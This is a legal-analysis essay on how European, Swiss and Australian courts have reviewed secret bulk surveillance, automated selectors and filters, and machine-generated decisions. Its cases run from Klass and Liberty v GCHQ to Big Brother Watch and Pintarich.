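Since 1978, the European Court of Human Rights has accepted that people can sometimes challenge secret surveillance without proving that they were subjected to it. In *Klass v. Germany*, the German government asked the court to reject a complaint about secret surveillance because the applicants could not claim to be "victims". The judges replied that the mere existence of a surveillance law could make someone a victim, since otherwise surveillance would escape review because it was secret.

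Later judgments differed on how much an applicant had to show. In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the court let a man who suspected that the authorities were intercepting his business calls challenge the British legislation without proof, but he lost on the merits. In *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), which a Russian publisher brought over the security services' direct access to mobile networks, the court set two conditions. First, the law must be capable of affecting the applicant, either because he belongs to a group it targets or because it covers everyone who uses a communication service. Second, he must show that his own situation puts him potentially at risk, unless there is no effective domestic remedy, in which case he need not show any personal risk.

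"Potentially at risk" is a much easier test to meet than "certainly impending", but the court then reviews the legislation rather than any particular use of it. Zakharov won without learning whether anyone had listened to his calls, and this kind of review would not reveal a faulty selector used under a well-drafted law.

Switzerland's highest court later took a similar approach to the country's bulk interception. According to the Swiss Bundesverwaltungsgericht, the highest court held that capturing broad data streams created a risk that the intelligence service would process the claimants' data, and that this entitled them to ask for the surveillance to stop. Härting had made much the same argument. The Swiss claimants included a lawyer and several journalists.

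### Assumed facts in London

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which decides claims against the British agencies, was the only one of these bodies that also investigated such claims itself. Singh (2025), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, explained that complainants often need only set out what they know or believe. The agencies must give the tribunal whatever documents it requires, and it can send inspectors to check an assertion that no records exist. But the tribunal dismisses the vast majority of complaints as "frivolous or vexatious".

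For the rest, the tribunal developed a two-stage procedure. It first hears legal argument in public on assumed facts, so that lawyers on both sides can argue about a surveillance programme while the government continues to neither confirm nor deny it. It then checks the agencies' records in closed session to find out what happened. The tribunal began sitting in public in 2003, in a case brought by the same Kennedy who later went to Strasbourg, after ruling that a blanket requirement of private hearings was invalid.

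Ten organisations, including Liberty, Privacy International and Amnesty International, brought the main British case after the leaks, *Liberty and others v. GCHQ*. The tribunal heard argument for five days in July 2014. It assumed, for the sake of argument, that the NSA had obtained the organisations' communications and passed them to GCHQ, and that GCHQ had intercepted other communications of theirs under Tempora. It also examined GCHQ's unpublished internal rules in private, at the government's request.

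The tribunal ruled in December 2014 that the British system of bulk interception was lawful. In February 2015 it ruled that the arrangements for receiving American material had been unlawful until the government disclosed some of the rules during the case. According to Bernal's *Liberty and others vs. GCHQ and others*, this was the first complaint against the intelligence services that the tribunal had upheld in 15 years. The tribunal had still not said whether GCHQ had intercepted anything from any of the ten complainants.

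### Two errors at GCHQ

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal gave its answer on 22 June 2015. It had required the agencies to disclose the documents it needed, and had set out to identify "with precision" what they had intercepted, kept and used, for how long, and whether they had kept it in line with their own procedures. Its *Amended Open Determination* (2015), which corrects the original text, contains two findings against GCHQ.

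GCHQ lawfully intercepted and opened e-mails of Amnesty International, but overlooked the time limit in its internal policies and kept them "materially longer" than allowed. Nobody opened them after the limit expired. The tribunal called the breach technical, but held that it violated the right to privacy in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because keeping intercepted material interferes with that right whether or not anyone later uses it.

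The other finding concerned the Legal Resources Centre, a South African human rights organisation. GCHQ had intercepted communications from an e-mail address associated with the centre and selected them for examination. The tribunal thought the interception lawful and the selection proportionate, but GCHQ had not followed its internal procedure for selection, which was also a breach of Article 8. GCHQ did not use the material or keep a record of it.

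The tribunal did not publish how it found either error, but its reasoning suggests how. It had held in December that the agencies must record how they receive, handle and destroy intercepted material, and must open those records to inspectors. One case involved a written time limit and the other a written selection procedure, so the tribunal could compare what GCHQ had done with the rule. It treated these internal rules as part of the "law" that the Convention requires, so breaking one was enough to breach the Convention. The material in the Legal Resources Centre's case was gone, so some trace of the selection, or at least someone's account of it, must have survived.

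The tribunal had already ruled that nobody could sensibly sort communications at the moment of interception, and that proportionality became an issue at selection for examination. It therefore did not have to decide whether a machine had correctly picked out either organisation's messages. On that approach, the tribunal would probably never have considered a wrong match that no one selected for examination.

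Each of the two organisations received a single paragraph of explanation. The tribunal's rules forbid it to reveal anything that would prejudice national security, so neither learned when GCHQ had intercepted its messages, how many there were, or what had drawn attention to them. The tribunal can award compensation and quash a warrant, as the judges noted in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. It awarded no compensation here, finding that neither organisation had suffered material harm and that its public declaration was sufficient. It ordered GCHQ to destroy the e-mails it had kept too long and to confirm within 14 days that it had done so. It also sent the Prime Minister a secret report because it wanted steps taken to prevent both breaches from recurring.

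The other eight organisations learned only that the tribunal had made "no determination" in their favour. As Singh explained, this can mean that the agencies had no interest in the complainant, or that they did and acted lawfully. Complainants cannot tell which from the tribunal's standard letter. One such letter, from a case about computer hacking, appears in the European Court of Human Rights' *Privacy International and Others v. the United Kingdom*. Apart from the result, it contained little more than a statement that the tribunal had considered all the relevant evidence.

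Amnesty was at first in this group. The tribunal's original determination named the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights as the organisation whose e-mails GCHQ had kept too long, and lawyers reported it that way, for example in Monckton Chambers' *Tribunal finds GCHQ unlawfully monitored human rights groups* (2015). The Independent Surveillance Review, an expert panel that reported the same summer, said the tribunal had made no determination on Amnesty's complaint. In July the tribunal corrected itself, saying that the e-mails were Amnesty's, and changed the Egyptian group's result to "no determination".

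Neither organisation could have spotted the mistake, because the Egyptian group could not test a finding about secret files and Amnesty's result was consistent with GCHQ never having touched its e-mails. Two years earlier, Amnesty's American section had lost in the US Supreme Court, which found its fears about the NSA too speculative. The British case involved a different agency and a different country's law, but it suggests that such fears are not fanciful.

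### Whether deletion cures the harm

Härting sued again, this time over his e-mails from 2012, and faced a stronger version of the argument that had defeated him before. The Federal Administrative Court's *Judgment of 14 December 2016* (2016) held that when the BND deletes an irrelevant e-mail at once, it removes any interference "immediately and without consequence", which leaves nothing for a court to declare unlawful.

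There are good reasons not to require the BND to notify everyone whose e-mail its search picks up. Software compares the e-mail with a list, an employee may glance at it, nobody works out who sent it, and nothing happens to the sender. The German constitution requires the BND to delete data it does not need. To notify everyone concerned, the BND would have to identify them and keep data it would otherwise delete, which would intrude on them more than the original search did. With 37 million hits, many of them spam, a duty to notify would also have been close to absurd.

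But deletion ends an interference without undoing it, and the same court had accepted in 2014 that a claimant can ask for a declaration about something that is over. Härting lacked proof because the BND had erased the messages and, in time, the logs. The timing was little better in the second case, where the parliamentary report on 2012 came out on 19 December 2013, 12 days before the logs were due for deletion.

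The argument also assumes that the agency deletes everything it should. The judges in 2016 assumed that the BND had done so "properly, immediately and completely". GCHQ also had a deletion rule but overlooked it, which the British tribunal discovered by investigating. If GCHQ had erased Amnesty's e-mails on time, it would not have committed that breach, and the tribunal might have found nothing.

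The German court replied that other bodies oversee the BND on the public's behalf. The G10 Commission, appointed by parliament, reviews the search terms, can inspect the BND's data and software, and takes complaints. On this view, a law that may validly withhold notice from people need not preserve evidence for them either. This relies heavily on one commission, which was already responsible for checking whether search terms were selective enough when the BND used those of 2010. Individual notice has not provided an effective alternative. The broadcaster DW quoted a statement by Reporters Without Borders that in 40 years no court had reviewed a BND measure as a result of notification.

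An agency can delete a message and still keep evidence of what it did. A log of how often each search term matched, and how often staff found the result useful, need not identify any sender. Such a log would not have told Härting whether the BND had read his e-mail, but it would have let a judge assess the search terms. The British tribunal preserved evidence another way. Once it had identified Amnesty's e-mails, it ordered GCHQ to give one printed copy to the independent commissioner who inspected interception. The commissioner was to keep the copy for five years in case of further proceedings. GCHQ could see it only with the tribunal's permission, and never for intelligence purposes.

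Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear Härting's second case in April 2017, and he applied to Strasbourg that November. In *Reporters Without Borders, German Section and Niko Härting against Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights asked, among other things, whether he had any effective remedy, given the proof that German courts demanded and how quickly the BND deletes data. The argument that deletion was a cure had also relied on a 1999 constitutional ruling. In its *Order of 8 October 2024* (2024), the Federal Constitutional Court described the BND's newer power to search for cyber threats as significantly more intrusive than the powers in that case.

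Under a government draft of July 2026, immediate deletion would no longer be the norm. Mihr and colleagues, who oppose the draft, report that the BND could keep the content of communications for up to six months and search it with new terms during that time.

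## 2018–2021: European courts treat machine selection as an interference with rights

Several governments took the position that surveillance begins only when a person looks at the data, and the idea that prompt deletion cures the harm was part of that position. Security agencies made a similar argument in the British litigation before the European Court of Human Rights, according to Ní Loideáin (2021), in *Bulk Surveillance*. They wanted the judges to consider collection, filtering and examination separately, and to apply the right to private life only to examination.

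The argument has some merit, because an agency cannot find one relevant message without scanning many irrelevant ones, and the scan has no consequences for most senders. The American surveillance court has accepted a version of the argument for some machine steps since 2023. But in Europe, the argument would end most cases at the first step. A European court asks whether the state has interfered with a right before it asks whether the state can justify the interference. If scanning is not an interference, a government never has to justify how its software selects messages, even if the software selects them badly.

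### Number plates in Bavaria

The question of whether machine selection interferes with rights arose in a case against the police rather than an intelligence agency. A driver, called Mr E. in the published ruling, asked the courts to stop police in Bavaria from recording his car. He had homes in Bavaria and Austria and drove between them. The police used readers that covertly recorded the number plates of passing cars, with the place, time and direction of travel. Software compared each plate with lists that the police had chosen for the operation and deleted the record at once if it found no match. If it found a match, an officer compared the camera image with the police record on a screen, and deleted the camera's record by hand if the machine had misread the plate.

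Mr E. lost three times. The Bavarian Higher Administrative Court held that a check without a match did not interfere with his rights. The only interference it accepted was the real risk of a false positive, which it thought the law justified. In 2014 the Federal Administrative Court, which also decided Härting's cases, held that this risk was not an interference either, because an officer who looks at a false match does so only to make up for an imperfect machine. Mr E.'s plate was not on any police list, so a correct match was impossible, and the court saw no need to ask whether the law was constitutional. On that reasoning, only a driver whom the police were looking for could have challenged the system.

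The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 18 December 2018* (2018) overturned this result. The court had long recognised an exception for data that the authorities collect untargeted and for purely technical reasons, have no interest in, and delete immediately without a trace. The unmatched plates did not fall under this exception. Police cannot find a wanted car without checking the others, so those cars were a "necessary and intended part" of the operation. Officials had an interest in every plate as the car passed, even if that interest ended a fraction of a second later. The judges added that drivers could continue unhindered only if the police lists contained nothing about them. Automation did not help the government's case either, because it let the police check far more people than officers could have checked by eye.

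The Federal Constitutional Court distinguished speed cameras, which measure how someone is driving and photograph the car only after a violation. So it did not hold that every sensor pointed at the public interferes with rights. The judges adopted the new position by five votes to two, as recorded at the end of the ruling, reversing the court's 2008 decision on number plates.

The judges considered the government's points later, when they assessed how serious the interference was. They accepted that the speed of the comparison, the deletion and the lack of consequences made it much less serious, but found that the secrecy and the number of blameless people involved made it more so. They concluded that the police needed specific grounds for each operation and a sufficiently important aim.

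The Federal Constitutional Court also objected that the law did not require the police to document why they had used the number plate readers. It reasoned that officials who must account for a decision make it more carefully, that the data protection officer cannot supervise without a record, and that a record makes it easier for an administrative court to review the measure. The duty covers the decision to run an operation and the choice of police lists, not each match. This is a practical answer to the missing human decision, since it requires a record of the decisions people do make.

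The ruling also weakens the reasoning about immediate deletion on which Härting lost in 2016, because the constitutional judges said that a check must be assessed in the same way whatever its result. It came too late to help Härting, whose second case they had declined to hear 20 months earlier, and it concerned the right to control one's personal data, not the secrecy of telecommunications.

### A filter that cannot catch everything

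In May 2020 the court applied the same test to bulk interception. Reporters sans frontières and seven individuals, some of them journalists, had challenged the law under which the BND searched communications between foreigners abroad. The German government argued that the constitution did not protect foreigners in other countries from this surveillance. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) rejected that view and then examined how the BND's machines worked.

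Software first sorted the intercepted traffic and discarded what was technically useless. A filter called DAFIS then tried to remove communications involving German citizens or people in Germany, whom this law did not allow the BND to target. It looked for signs such as a German domain name or IP address, and checked the communications against a BND list of numbers and addresses known to belong to protected people. The system then searched the content of the remaining communications for selectors, about 90% of which were identifiers such as e-mail addresses, and deleted communications that did not match. Employees read the matches and passed on about 260 items a day.

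The reasoning in the number-plate case applied to the foreign complainants. The BND collected their data deliberately, to check whether it contained anything useful, so it interfered with their rights even if it deleted the data afterwards.

For the eighth complainant, a German citizen, the court accepted part of the government's position. The BND was not seeking Germans' messages, and if the filter removed them without a trace after the technical sorting, there was in principle no interference. Yet the filter has to inspect a message to identify it as a German's, and may do so by comparing it with a list, much as the Bavarian software compared plates. A machine comparison can therefore count as an interference when the state uses it to find people but not to exclude them.

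But some Germans' messages got past the filter, matched a selector and reached an employee, who was supposed to delete them. The German complainant could succeed as well only because these filtering errors caused an interference.

The government said the system could match an IP address to a country with 98% certainty. The two sides disagreed about how reliable the filter was and whether a better one was possible. The court sent technical questions to the government, the internet industry association eco, the company T-Systems and the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, and heard them all in person. Even so, it recorded that the number of communications wrongly classified as foreign was unknown.

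The 98% figure is not enough to estimate how many domestic connections get past the filter. If it means that the software places 2% of addresses in the wrong country, the software would place 200,000 out of 10 million connections from Germany abroad. The filter's other checks would catch some of these. But someone in Munich who goes online through a foreign server will appear to be abroad even when the software locates the address correctly. Judge Bates had a usable estimate because NSA staff had read a large sample. The German judges were reviewing a statute, so they only needed to know that the filter could not separate everything.

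They set out what the new law would have to require of it:

- The software must separate protected communications and delete them without a trace, by every available means, before any employee analyses the data.
- The BND must keep developing its filters as science and technology advance.
- If an employee later recognises a protected message, the BND must delete it at once without using it. Parliament may make an exception for a message that itself points to an immediate and specific danger, for example to someone's life, but a court-like body must oversee such uses.

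The court required the BND to use the best filter technically possible but set no maximum error rate. An overseer can therefore object that the BND has ignored a better method, but cannot cite an error rate above which the filter is unlawful. Setting no limit is probably sensible when nobody knows the present rate, though it also gives the agency little reason to measure it.

As with the NSA's bundles, the errors that matter most for rights remain in the agency's own data. An employee may eventually notice errors in content, but is much less likely to notice them in traffic data (who contacted whom, and when), because the BND stored all the traffic data that passed the filter without applying selectors and analysed it mainly by computer. A wrongly classified German's data could have stayed in that store without anyone noticing. The court limited such storage to six months and warned that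 analysing traffic data can reveal more about people's habits and movements than reading individual messages.

### Two kinds of control

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that hardly anyone under this surveillance would ever be able to sue, because the BND need not notify people abroad. A notice could even endanger them by drawing their own government's attention. To compensate, the court required unusually strict independent oversight, divided between two kinds of body.

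One review body had to resemble a court. Its members needed the independence of judges, many of them needed long judicial experience, and their written decisions had to bind the BND. They would review the main decisions: surveillance measures, warrants, the sharing of sensitive data, and selectors aimed at people who might be dangerous or whose communications were confidential, such as journalists and lawyers. The BND told the Constitutional Court that about 5% of its selectors targeted individuals who might face action.

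The other was to be an administrative body that made random checks of the whole process on its own initiative. It had to be able to examine individual decisions, the design of the data processing and the filters, and the technical equipment. The court expected it to employ computer specialists and, where necessary, to build its own databases and software for testing. Both bodies were to have access to all files and premises and to information about the BND's software. The BND had to document each step well enough for them to do their work.

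This was the most thorough answer any court had yet given to the problem of reviewing machine selection, because review did not depend on a complaint or on a decision about a particular message. However, the constitution requires only that the body best placed to discover that a filter or model works badly have a right to object. That body can refer fundamental legal questions to the court-like body, but the constitution does not require that anyone outside the BND be able to order a filter switched off merely because it performs poorly.

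The court said little about newer kinds of analysis. It required parliament to regulate intrusive methods, including complex comparisons of data, and to uphold the ban on discrimination. Parliament "may also have to" set rules for how the BND uses algorithms, so that the overseers can review them. (The same court was firmer about police data-analysis software in 2023.) The old law could remain in force until the end of 2021 at the latest.

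### Strasbourg: interference by degrees

The European Court of Human Rights had begun to examine the same problem in British bulk interception with its first judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, in September 2018. The court noted that analysts chose carefully what to open and kept records, but they chose from a list that software had produced using selectors and criteria that no independent body had checked beforehand. Only a later audit or complaint could reveal these. It concluded that filtering and selection needed stronger safeguards when the warrant itself restricted so little.

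The applicants, who included the ten organisations from the case against GCHQ, asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, the court's largest panel. The Grand Chamber gave judgment on 25 May 2021, the same day it decided a Swedish case. It divided bulk interception into four stages and held that the right to private life applied at each stage.

| Stage | Who or what does the work | Main safeguard |
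|---|---|---|
| Interception and first storage | The agency taps chosen links | Independent authorisation of the aim and scope |
| Applying selectors to the stored data | Mostly software | Authorised categories of selectors, with recorded reasons for those tied to a person |
| Examination | Analysts | Set procedures for selecting and examining material |
| Keeping, using and sharing the result | The agency and its partners | Time limits, rules on destruction and precautions before sharing |

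In the judges' view, the interference grew from one stage to the next. Intercepting a message and immediately discarding it was not a particularly significant intrusion, a finding that gave the governments part of what they had asked for. Storing the message was more serious, even in a coded form that only a computer could read. The need for safeguards was greatest at the end, when an analyst examined someone's messages or the agency analysed information about a particular person.

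This scale fits a process in which analysts interpret the results of simple machine matching, but it fits less well when software links years of traffic data into a picture of someone's life before any analyst looks. Ní Loideáin notes that such data mining can make access to the content of communications unnecessary, so the most revealing step may come in what the court treated as the middle of the process.

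The judges derived what they called "end-to-end safeguards" from the scale. At each stage, someone has to assess whether the measure is necessary and proportionate. An independent body must authorise the operation at the outset. It must be supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards.

*Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* accepts that an authorisation cannot list every selector, because there are too many and they change too often. The authorisation should at least name the types or categories, since selectors determine which communications an analyst can examine. For "strong selectors linked to identifiable individuals", the agency must justify each one, record the justification "scrupulously" and have someone, who may work for the agency, verify it separately before the selector is used. The German court had asked for more than this internal check, wanting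 a court-like body to approve selectors aimed at people who might be dangerous. The *Big Brother Watch* judgment also requires agencies to keep detailed records at every stage so that an independent authority can supervise them.

The European Court of Human Rights voted unanimously against the British bulk interception regime, according to its *UK surveillance regime* (2021). The regime failed because no independent body had authorised the interception, the warrant applications did not name categories of selectors, and nobody inside the agencies had to give prior approval for selectors tied to individuals. By the time of the ruling, Britain had replaced the law and given judicial commissioners a role in approving warrants, though Ní Loideáin doubts that this makes the approval independent enough.

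### Sweden's review without reasons

Swedish law was stronger at the start of the process. A special court had to approve signals intelligence operations, and an inspectorate reviewed them later (Verfassungsblog, 2021). The applicant, the legal foundation Centrum för rättvisa, could not show that anyone had intercepted its messages. In 2018, seven judges unanimously found nothing wrong with the system, but the Grand Chamber later disagreed by 15 votes to 2, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Insufficient safeguards in bulk signals-intelligence gathering risked arbitrariness and abuse* (2021) reports.

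In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found three faults in Sweden's interception regime. The law did not clearly require the destruction of intercepted material without personal data, and it did not require officials to consider privacy before passing material to foreign partners. The third fault concerned the inspectorate, which gave the signals agency access to the cables that the special court had approved and later had to judge the operations it had helped make possible. People could ask the inspectorate to check whether the agency had intercepted their communications, but it did not give them a reasoned decision.

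Reasons serve the same purpose here as the police records in Bavaria. If an inspector finds a faulty match acceptable, a statement that the check took place does not show whether the inspector understood the fault. The Strasbourg court was not entirely consistent about this. It was satisfied with the British tribunal, which had told eight of the ten organisations only that it had made no determination in their favour. The difference seems to be that the tribunal also publishes reasoned rulings on the law.

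Sweden added an independent review after the event to its rules in 2024. The committee that monitors compliance with the court's judgments then closed the case, according to the Council of Europe's *Sweden Committee of Ministers ends its supervision of a case concerning shortcomings*.

### Judges and critics who wanted more

Some members of the Grand Chamber thought the judgment was too lenient on governments. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, whom Ní Loideáin quotes, wrote that because surveillance had become so much more powerful, the standards "should be more exacting than those of 2006 or 2008". He thought the judgment had made them less exacting.

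In their *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* (2021), four other judges, including Lemmens and Vehabović, disagree with the majority only about intercepted material that British agencies request from foreign services, where the majority had found no violation by 12 votes to 5. This issue also matters for machine errors, because an agency that receives a match from a partner may know nothing about the selector or model that produced it.

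Ní Loideáin criticises the court's method. The applicants had asked it to update its minimum safeguards for new technology. It instead set out eight criteria, ranging from the grounds for interception to the powers of the body that reviews it, and said it would make a "global assessment" of the whole system. She argues that the criteria amount to little more than good practice, because no single one is a minimum that a country has to meet. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) adds that access to data no longer counts as "a separate and further interference". Germany's constitutional court, by contrast, still treats collection, analysis, manual screening and sharing as separate interferences, each of which the government has to justify. Under a global assessment, good supervision at the end of the process might make up for poor control of the software used earlier.

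The Strasbourg approach makes the outcome of the next case hard to predict. The defence, which may be right, is that 46 countries organise their agencies differently and that a rigid list would soon be out of date.

### Later rulings in Germany and Switzerland

On 8 October 2024 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied its standards to another BND power, the search for cyber threats in communications between Germany and other countries. It accepted the power in principle but found the law inadequate, partly because it did not sufficiently provide for removing purely domestic communications, and partly because supervision by the G10 Commission did not sufficiently resemble that of a court. In 2016 the Federal Administrative Court had cited this commission as a reason why Härting did not need a remedy of his own. The Constitutional Court let the provisions stand until the end of 2026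 at the latest, and this deadline is part of the background to the government's draft of July 2026.

In the Swiss case, a national court applied the Strasbourg criteria one by one. The association Digitale Gesellschaft and seven individuals had asked the Swiss intelligence service in 2017 to stop intercepting cable and radio traffic. The service replied that they were no more affected than anyone else. It later added that none of the claimants appeared in the relevant database in connection with an interception order.

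The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Urteil vom 19. November 2025* (2025) recounts why Switzerland's highest court found that assurance of little value. The database held only a fraction of what the machines had processed, and nobody had sorted the data by person when processing began. The service therefore could not have told the claimants what had happened to their messages at that stage. For this reason, the highest court let them challenge the "system" as a whole. It told the lower court to examine internal instructions, the service's actual practice and how the overseers worked, as well as the statute.

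The lower court ruled against the government in November 2025. Most of the faults it found were familiar, including weak supervision, no effective remedy, and no protection for journalists' sources or lawyers' clients. But according to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Massenüberwachung der grenzüberschreitenden Kommunikation ist nicht grundrechtskonform* (2025), the court also found no guarantee that the service processed only relevant and correct data. Earlier European judgments had dealt mainly with who authorises a search and who supervises it, whereas this court treated the accuracy of the results as one of the conditions for lawful bulk interception.

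The claimants' analysis, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Die Funk- und Kabelaufklärung lässt sich nicht grundrechtskonform ausgestalten* (2026), gives more detail, with references to the judgment. Swiss law already required the service to check personal data for relevance and accuracy before recording it, but the service did not do so. No statute required the service, or the military unit that runs the searches, to keep logs. The law had no special rule for selectors tied to identifiable people, and it did not require better methods for filtering out domestic communications, although the military unit was already working on them.

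Digitale Gesellschaft, which campaigns to end bulk interception, concludes that the programme must end because nobody could realistically verify everything it produces. The court instead gave parliament five years to repair the law, after which the interception must stop if the faults remain. The government could still appeal. Verification is nonetheless difficult, because an official usually has to read a person's message, and perhaps others as well, to find out whether its label is correct. Testing a sample would intrude on fewer people and give an error rate, but it would leave most of the errors uncorrected.

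Meanwhile, the Swiss supervisory authority was auditing whether the successive stages of sorting reduce the risk that the military unit keeps data it has no right to keep or no use for (AB-ND, 2025).

### Selectors that nobody chose

The rules of 2020 and 2021 assume that a selector is a term someone picked for a reason. Two hypothetical systems show where this assumption causes problems.

In the first, a model studies the contacts of known suspects and proposes 10,000 new phone numbers to search for. The Strasbourg rule covers the use of "every such selector", including those suggested by a machine, so the agency would have to justify each number that it can link to an identifiable person. If it could link all 10,000, at three minutes each, this would take 500 hours. The agency might instead enter the model's score as the justification and have a second official approve the numbers in batches.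 No judgment has settled whether this would count as separate and objective verification, but it is doubtful, because an official who cannot tell why the model proposed a number can confirm only that the model proposed it.

The second system uses no selectors. A model ranks every stored message by its resemblance to past intelligence reports, and an analyst opens the top 50. Read literally, the duty to justify individual selectors does not apply to this system, so an agency could avoid the duty by replacing its selectors with such a model.

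There is a good argument against that reading. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* explains why categories of selectors need authorisation, and the same reason applies to a ranking, which also determines what an analyst will see. The sender of message 51 is in the same position as someone whose address was not on the list. An authorisation could name the kind of model, its purpose and the data it works on, just as it names a category of selectors. But the court could still decide otherwise, because it judges the system as a whole and might accept close supervision instead of authorisation.

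The duty to keep detailed records at each stage is the broadest of the Strasbourg rules and certainly covers a ranking model. The judgment does not specify what the records should contain. A log of scores would meet the wording of the duty but be of little use to a supervisor. The Bavarian case suggests a more useful record of why officials decided to use the model, what data they chose for it and where they set the threshold. An agency could also add test results, including a sample of low-ranked messages. A court could then review those choices, although it would still not learn why the model ranked a particular person's e-mail where it did.

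It is also unclear when a search concerns an "identifiable" person. Suppose an analyst asks for every phone that visits a particular clinic, warehouse and school on the same day each week. The query contains no name or number, but it may describe only one person. If it counts as a selector tied to an individual, the agency needs recorded reasons and a second official's approval; otherwise it needs only an authorised category. The agency may not know which rule applied until it sees the result.

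## 2018–2025: whether a machine output counts as a decision in law

The European courts considered whether scanning a message interferes with a right. In ordinary judicial review, a claim can fail at an earlier stage, because much of the law applies only to a "decision", and a machine that scores an e-mail may not have made one. The clearest example of this problem is a case about an Australian tax bill rather than surveillance.

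### A letter its sender had not read

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and Ian Celantano, an official in Hobart, discussed the request with Pintarich and the accountant. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Celantano then typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and a computer system produced a letter and sent it from another location without him seeing it first.

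In the letter, dated 8 December, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The sum was about $318,000 less than Pintarich owed. He showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter in error and eventually cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

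Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He had meant to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest separately. He also wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel that much interest.

Pintarich argued that the letter had already cancelled the interest and that the office could not use the same power again. All three appeal judges agreed that his was the natural reading of the letter, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter expressed a conclusion, but nobody at the tax office had reached it. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority borrowed this test from an earlier refugee case. The issue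 there was whether a tribunal had finished deciding when a late submission arrived, and nobody doubted that its member had made up his mind. The majority accepted that the test might not suit every issue and that the result might look unfair to Pintarich, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, was sceptical about that, since government departments already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". He would have asked whether the official's conduct was part of the agency's normal practice, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Kerr reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typing error, he would still have made a decision. On the majority's approach, an agency can disown what it sent by showing that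 its official had something else in mind.

Kerr's test seems better for letters, because the recipient cannot know what the official was thinking. But neither test helps someone flagged by a surveillance system. The majority's test fails because no official has reached a conclusion about that person. Kerr's test probably fails too, because the label sits in a database that neither the person nor the public sees, so the world at large cannot understand it as a decision.

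A ruling that there was no decision would also have different consequences in surveillance. Pintarich wanted the computer's output to bind the tax office, and the output had no legal effect once the court ruled that there was no decision. An intelligence agency does not need its labels to have legal force, so analysts could go on searching by the label "procurement" even if a court ruled that nobody had decided to apply it to an e-mail.

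### Deeming the output to be an official's act

Parliaments can avoid the problem by declaring that a program's output counts as an official's decision. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a parliamentary committee by Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), reports that by 2024 Australia had 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions under a particular statute. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for departments that want new legislation, requires that any system making decisions under a statute have express legal authority, and that the legislation name, by position or title, a human who is ultimately responsible.

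The *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (Federal Register of Legislation, 20 August 2026) goes furthest of these laws. It lets the chief executive of the agency that funds support for disabled people use computer programs to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements and form "a state of mind". Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly automated discretionary decisions.

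According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the chief executive must authorise the program in writing and cannot delegate that task. Where the program will make judgements, the chief executive must also publish a decision tree. The tree lists circumstances in which the answer is always yes and others in which it is always no, and a person decides every remaining case. For example, a program might approve cheap equipment if it is on an approved list and fits the claimant's existing plan. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect, and the chief executive must be satisfied that the tree reflects how he or she would decide. The program's action then counts "for all purposes" as the chief executive's own.

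The law therefore does not have to treat the computer as thinking, because the mental process happens once, when the chief executive approves the tree, and it leaves a public record. The Act treats the program's decisions as the chief executive's own. Officials may not normally review decisions they were involved in making, so the Act needs an exception to let the chief executive review the program's decisions.

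Critics and the government disagree about how this affects people's rights. Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that automated decisions would be harder to review, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing replies that existing rights of review are unchanged. Both could be right, because someone may keep the right to appeal but struggle to show what was wrong with a rule that the program applied correctly.

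The same technique would only partly suit surveillance. Parliament could provide that every match counts as the act of the agency's director, which would give a court a decision by a named person. That might be enough for a list of selectors, because the rule is simple and someone chose each entry. It would work less well for a model that gives an e-mail a score of 0.83. "Flag anything above 0.8" is an objective rule, but no director could honestly be satisfied that the model weighs the evidence as he or she would, and the court would still have no reasons for the decision.

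Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. In 2023, the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing the government money, recommended that the government consider one. The attorney-general is developing a framework, and Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* proposes a mandatory one, but the government is unlikely to support the bill. iTnews reports that Australia's information commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so.

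### Finding something else to review

If no law deems a machine's output to be a decision, a claimant can challenge a human act behind the output. Suppose an agency adopts a model that flags any message scoring above 0.8, and a year later a team lowers the threshold to 0.7. The claimant's e-mail scores 0.74, so an analyst reads it.

| What the claimant challenges | Records that might exist | What would remain unknown |
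|---|---|---|
| The choice to use the model | Legal advice, a business case, the warrant | Whether the model was wrong about this e-mail |
| The lower threshold | A change log, perhaps with reasons | Why the e-mail scored 0.74 |
| The failure to test the model | Test reports, or their absence | Whether a test would have caught the error |
| What the agency did with the e-mail | Logs of storage, access and deletion | Why the model picked it out |

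The claimant has good reason to challenge the lowered threshold, since nobody would have read the e-mail without that change. The claimant would not need to show that the score was wrong. The court could ask whether the team had the power to lower the threshold, whether it considered how many more innocent people's messages analysts would open, and whether it wrote any of this down.

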